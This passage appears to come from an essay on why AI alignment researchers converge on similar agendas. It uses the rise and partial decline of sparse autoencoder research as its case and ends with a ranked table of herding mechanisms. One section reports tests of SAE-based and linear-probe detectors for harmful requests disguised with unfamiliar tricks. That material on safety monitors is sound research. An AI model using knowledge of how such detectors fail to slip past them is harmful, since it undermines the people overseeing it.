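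Researchers' choice of projects also depends on which models they can study. Training a full set of SAEs is expensive, so by releasing trained ones, Gemma Scope made it much cheaper for outsiders to work on SAEs, and on Gemma 2 in particular. This probably brought in people who could not otherwise have done such research, but it also means that a flaw in one set of SAEs could affect many papers.

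A newer possible cause is that organizations use the same AI systems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which leading models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

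If many alignment researchers ask the same few models what to try next, they may get similar and familiar suggestions. The Epoch tests measured the quality of the models' work, not how similar different users' projects became, so they don't show that this is happening. Researchers can also reject the suggestions, and those who work faster may have time to try more unusual ideas.

An experiment could test whether people who use the same AI model propose more similar projects. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants worked on the same task after random assignment to one of two AI models. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight. The pilot measured speed, but a similar experiment could ask participants to propose projects and compare their proposals.

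### The case of sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced their team was giving basic SAE research lower priority. They still thought SAEs were useful for some purposes, such as exploring why a model had behaved strangely, but suspected the field had invested too much in them.

They had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by tricks absent from the training data. They compared SAEs with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that each detect one property from a model's internal activity. The linear probes worked almost perfectly. A detector that used a single SAE concept failed even on the training examples. One that used about 20 concepts did well on familiar requests but noticeably worse on the new ones, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

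Smith and colleagues wrote that these results were "not enough to pivot on their own," and they also relied on negative results from other projects. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of SAEs.

Suppose a team is 80 percent sure that SAEs deserve priority, and that each negative result halves the odds. Its own negative result would leave it 67 percent sure, and three more from other groups would bring that down to 20 percent. This team combines its own evidence with everyone else's, whereas a team in a cascade would ignore its own result.

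However, the outside results were not fully independent. The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues had five authors, two of whom also worked on the DeepMind study. If all three outside results had reflected the same testing flaw, they should have counted as one, and the team in the example would still have been 50 percent sure.

Selection for visible progress explains the growth of SAE research well. Researchers could measure how accurately an SAE reconstructed a model's activity from a few concepts, improve the score and publish a paper. They did this for years before they knew whether a better score made SAEs more useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warned that the score may be a poor guide to usefulness, and Smith and colleagues recommended much less work on improving it.

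Rewards for duplicate successes also fit this growth, since researchers could publish papers on improved versions of SAEs. But such rewards would keep researchers working on SAEs as long as conferences accepted these papers, so they don't explain why the DeepMind team stopped focusing on SAEs soon after publishing one.

A cascade would produce rapid growth on little evidence and a sudden collapse after public bad news. SAE research did grow quickly, but early results gave researchers a real reason for interest, because SAEs found far more structure than chance would produce. The field also did not collapse, and Arb still counted 50 to 100 people working on this kind of research in 2025. Researchers also kept testing SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reported that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the true concepts in an artificial setting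 where those concepts were known.

A team worried about its reputation might have waited for others to move away from SAEs first. The DeepMind team announced its move publicly, which counts against reputation as an explanation, but the team was already well established and the other negative results partly protected it from blame. Pressure from Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, is a poor explanation for the popularity of SAEs in 2025, since it was asking applicants for alternatives that year.

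The team also reasoned somewhat like altruists or a planner. It argued that too many people in the field were working on SAEs given what SAEs were likely to achieve, but not that everyone should stop.

### When agreement is healthy

Independent agreement on an agenda is evidence in its favor, and a popular agenda gets shared tools and tests that help everyone working on it.

Research on SAEs also benefited from having several groups try them on different tasks, because researchers could tell that the disappointing results were probably not one team's bad luck. A single small group might have given up after one unlucky test or continued for years after a lucky one.

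Agreement among researchers is stronger evidence the more independent they are. Ten groups that agree provide less evidence if they all read the same guide, study the same model and apply to the same funder.

### How plausible each mechanism is

Selection for visible progress seems the most plausible cause of similar projects. It requires only that people and funders respond to results they can see, and it fits the history of SAEs. Common evidence, shared training and shared models seem the next most plausible causes, because they can lead people to agree even if they never consider one another's choices.

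Rewards for duplicate successes rank third. They probably affect companies as well as nonprofits, but nobody has measured how much of the reward researchers keep when another group succeeds at the same project. The priorities of large funders rank just below. These clearly could influence applicants, but funders have sometimes encouraged variety, and company researchers don't depend on them.

Reputational herding and cascades are less plausible as main causes because alignment researchers publish many of their reasons for choosing projects. Reputational herding is slightly more plausible than cascades, since published reasons don't remove the fear of failing alone. Shared AI systems are less plausible than either for now, because most current agendas predate heavy use of AI in research, and altruism is the least plausible. The influence of shared AI systems could grow quickly, though.

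| Rank | Mechanism | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selection for visible progress | With several years of guaranteed funding, researchers stay on hard agendas longer, though their opinions of the agendas don't change |
| 2 | Common evidence, training and models | Researchers choose alike even when they can't see others' choices and have secure funding, and become less alike if they learn from different material |
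| 3 | Payment for duplicate successes | Researchers spread out when a funder pays less for a second success, with the same evidence and the same favored topics |
| 4 | Funders' priorities | Applicants change topics when a funder changes its list of favorites without any new research results |
| 5 | Reputational herding | Researchers choose more unusual projects when future employers and funders can't find out who chose them |
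| 6 | Informational cascades | Researchers join a popular agenda despite private evidence against it, and leave when they learn that earlier entrants had little evidence |
| 7 | Shared AI systems | Researchers randomly assigned to the same AI model propose more similar projects than those assigned to different models |
| 8 | Altruists who fail to coordinate | Researchers with nothing to gain personally crowd together until they learn one another's plans, then spread out |
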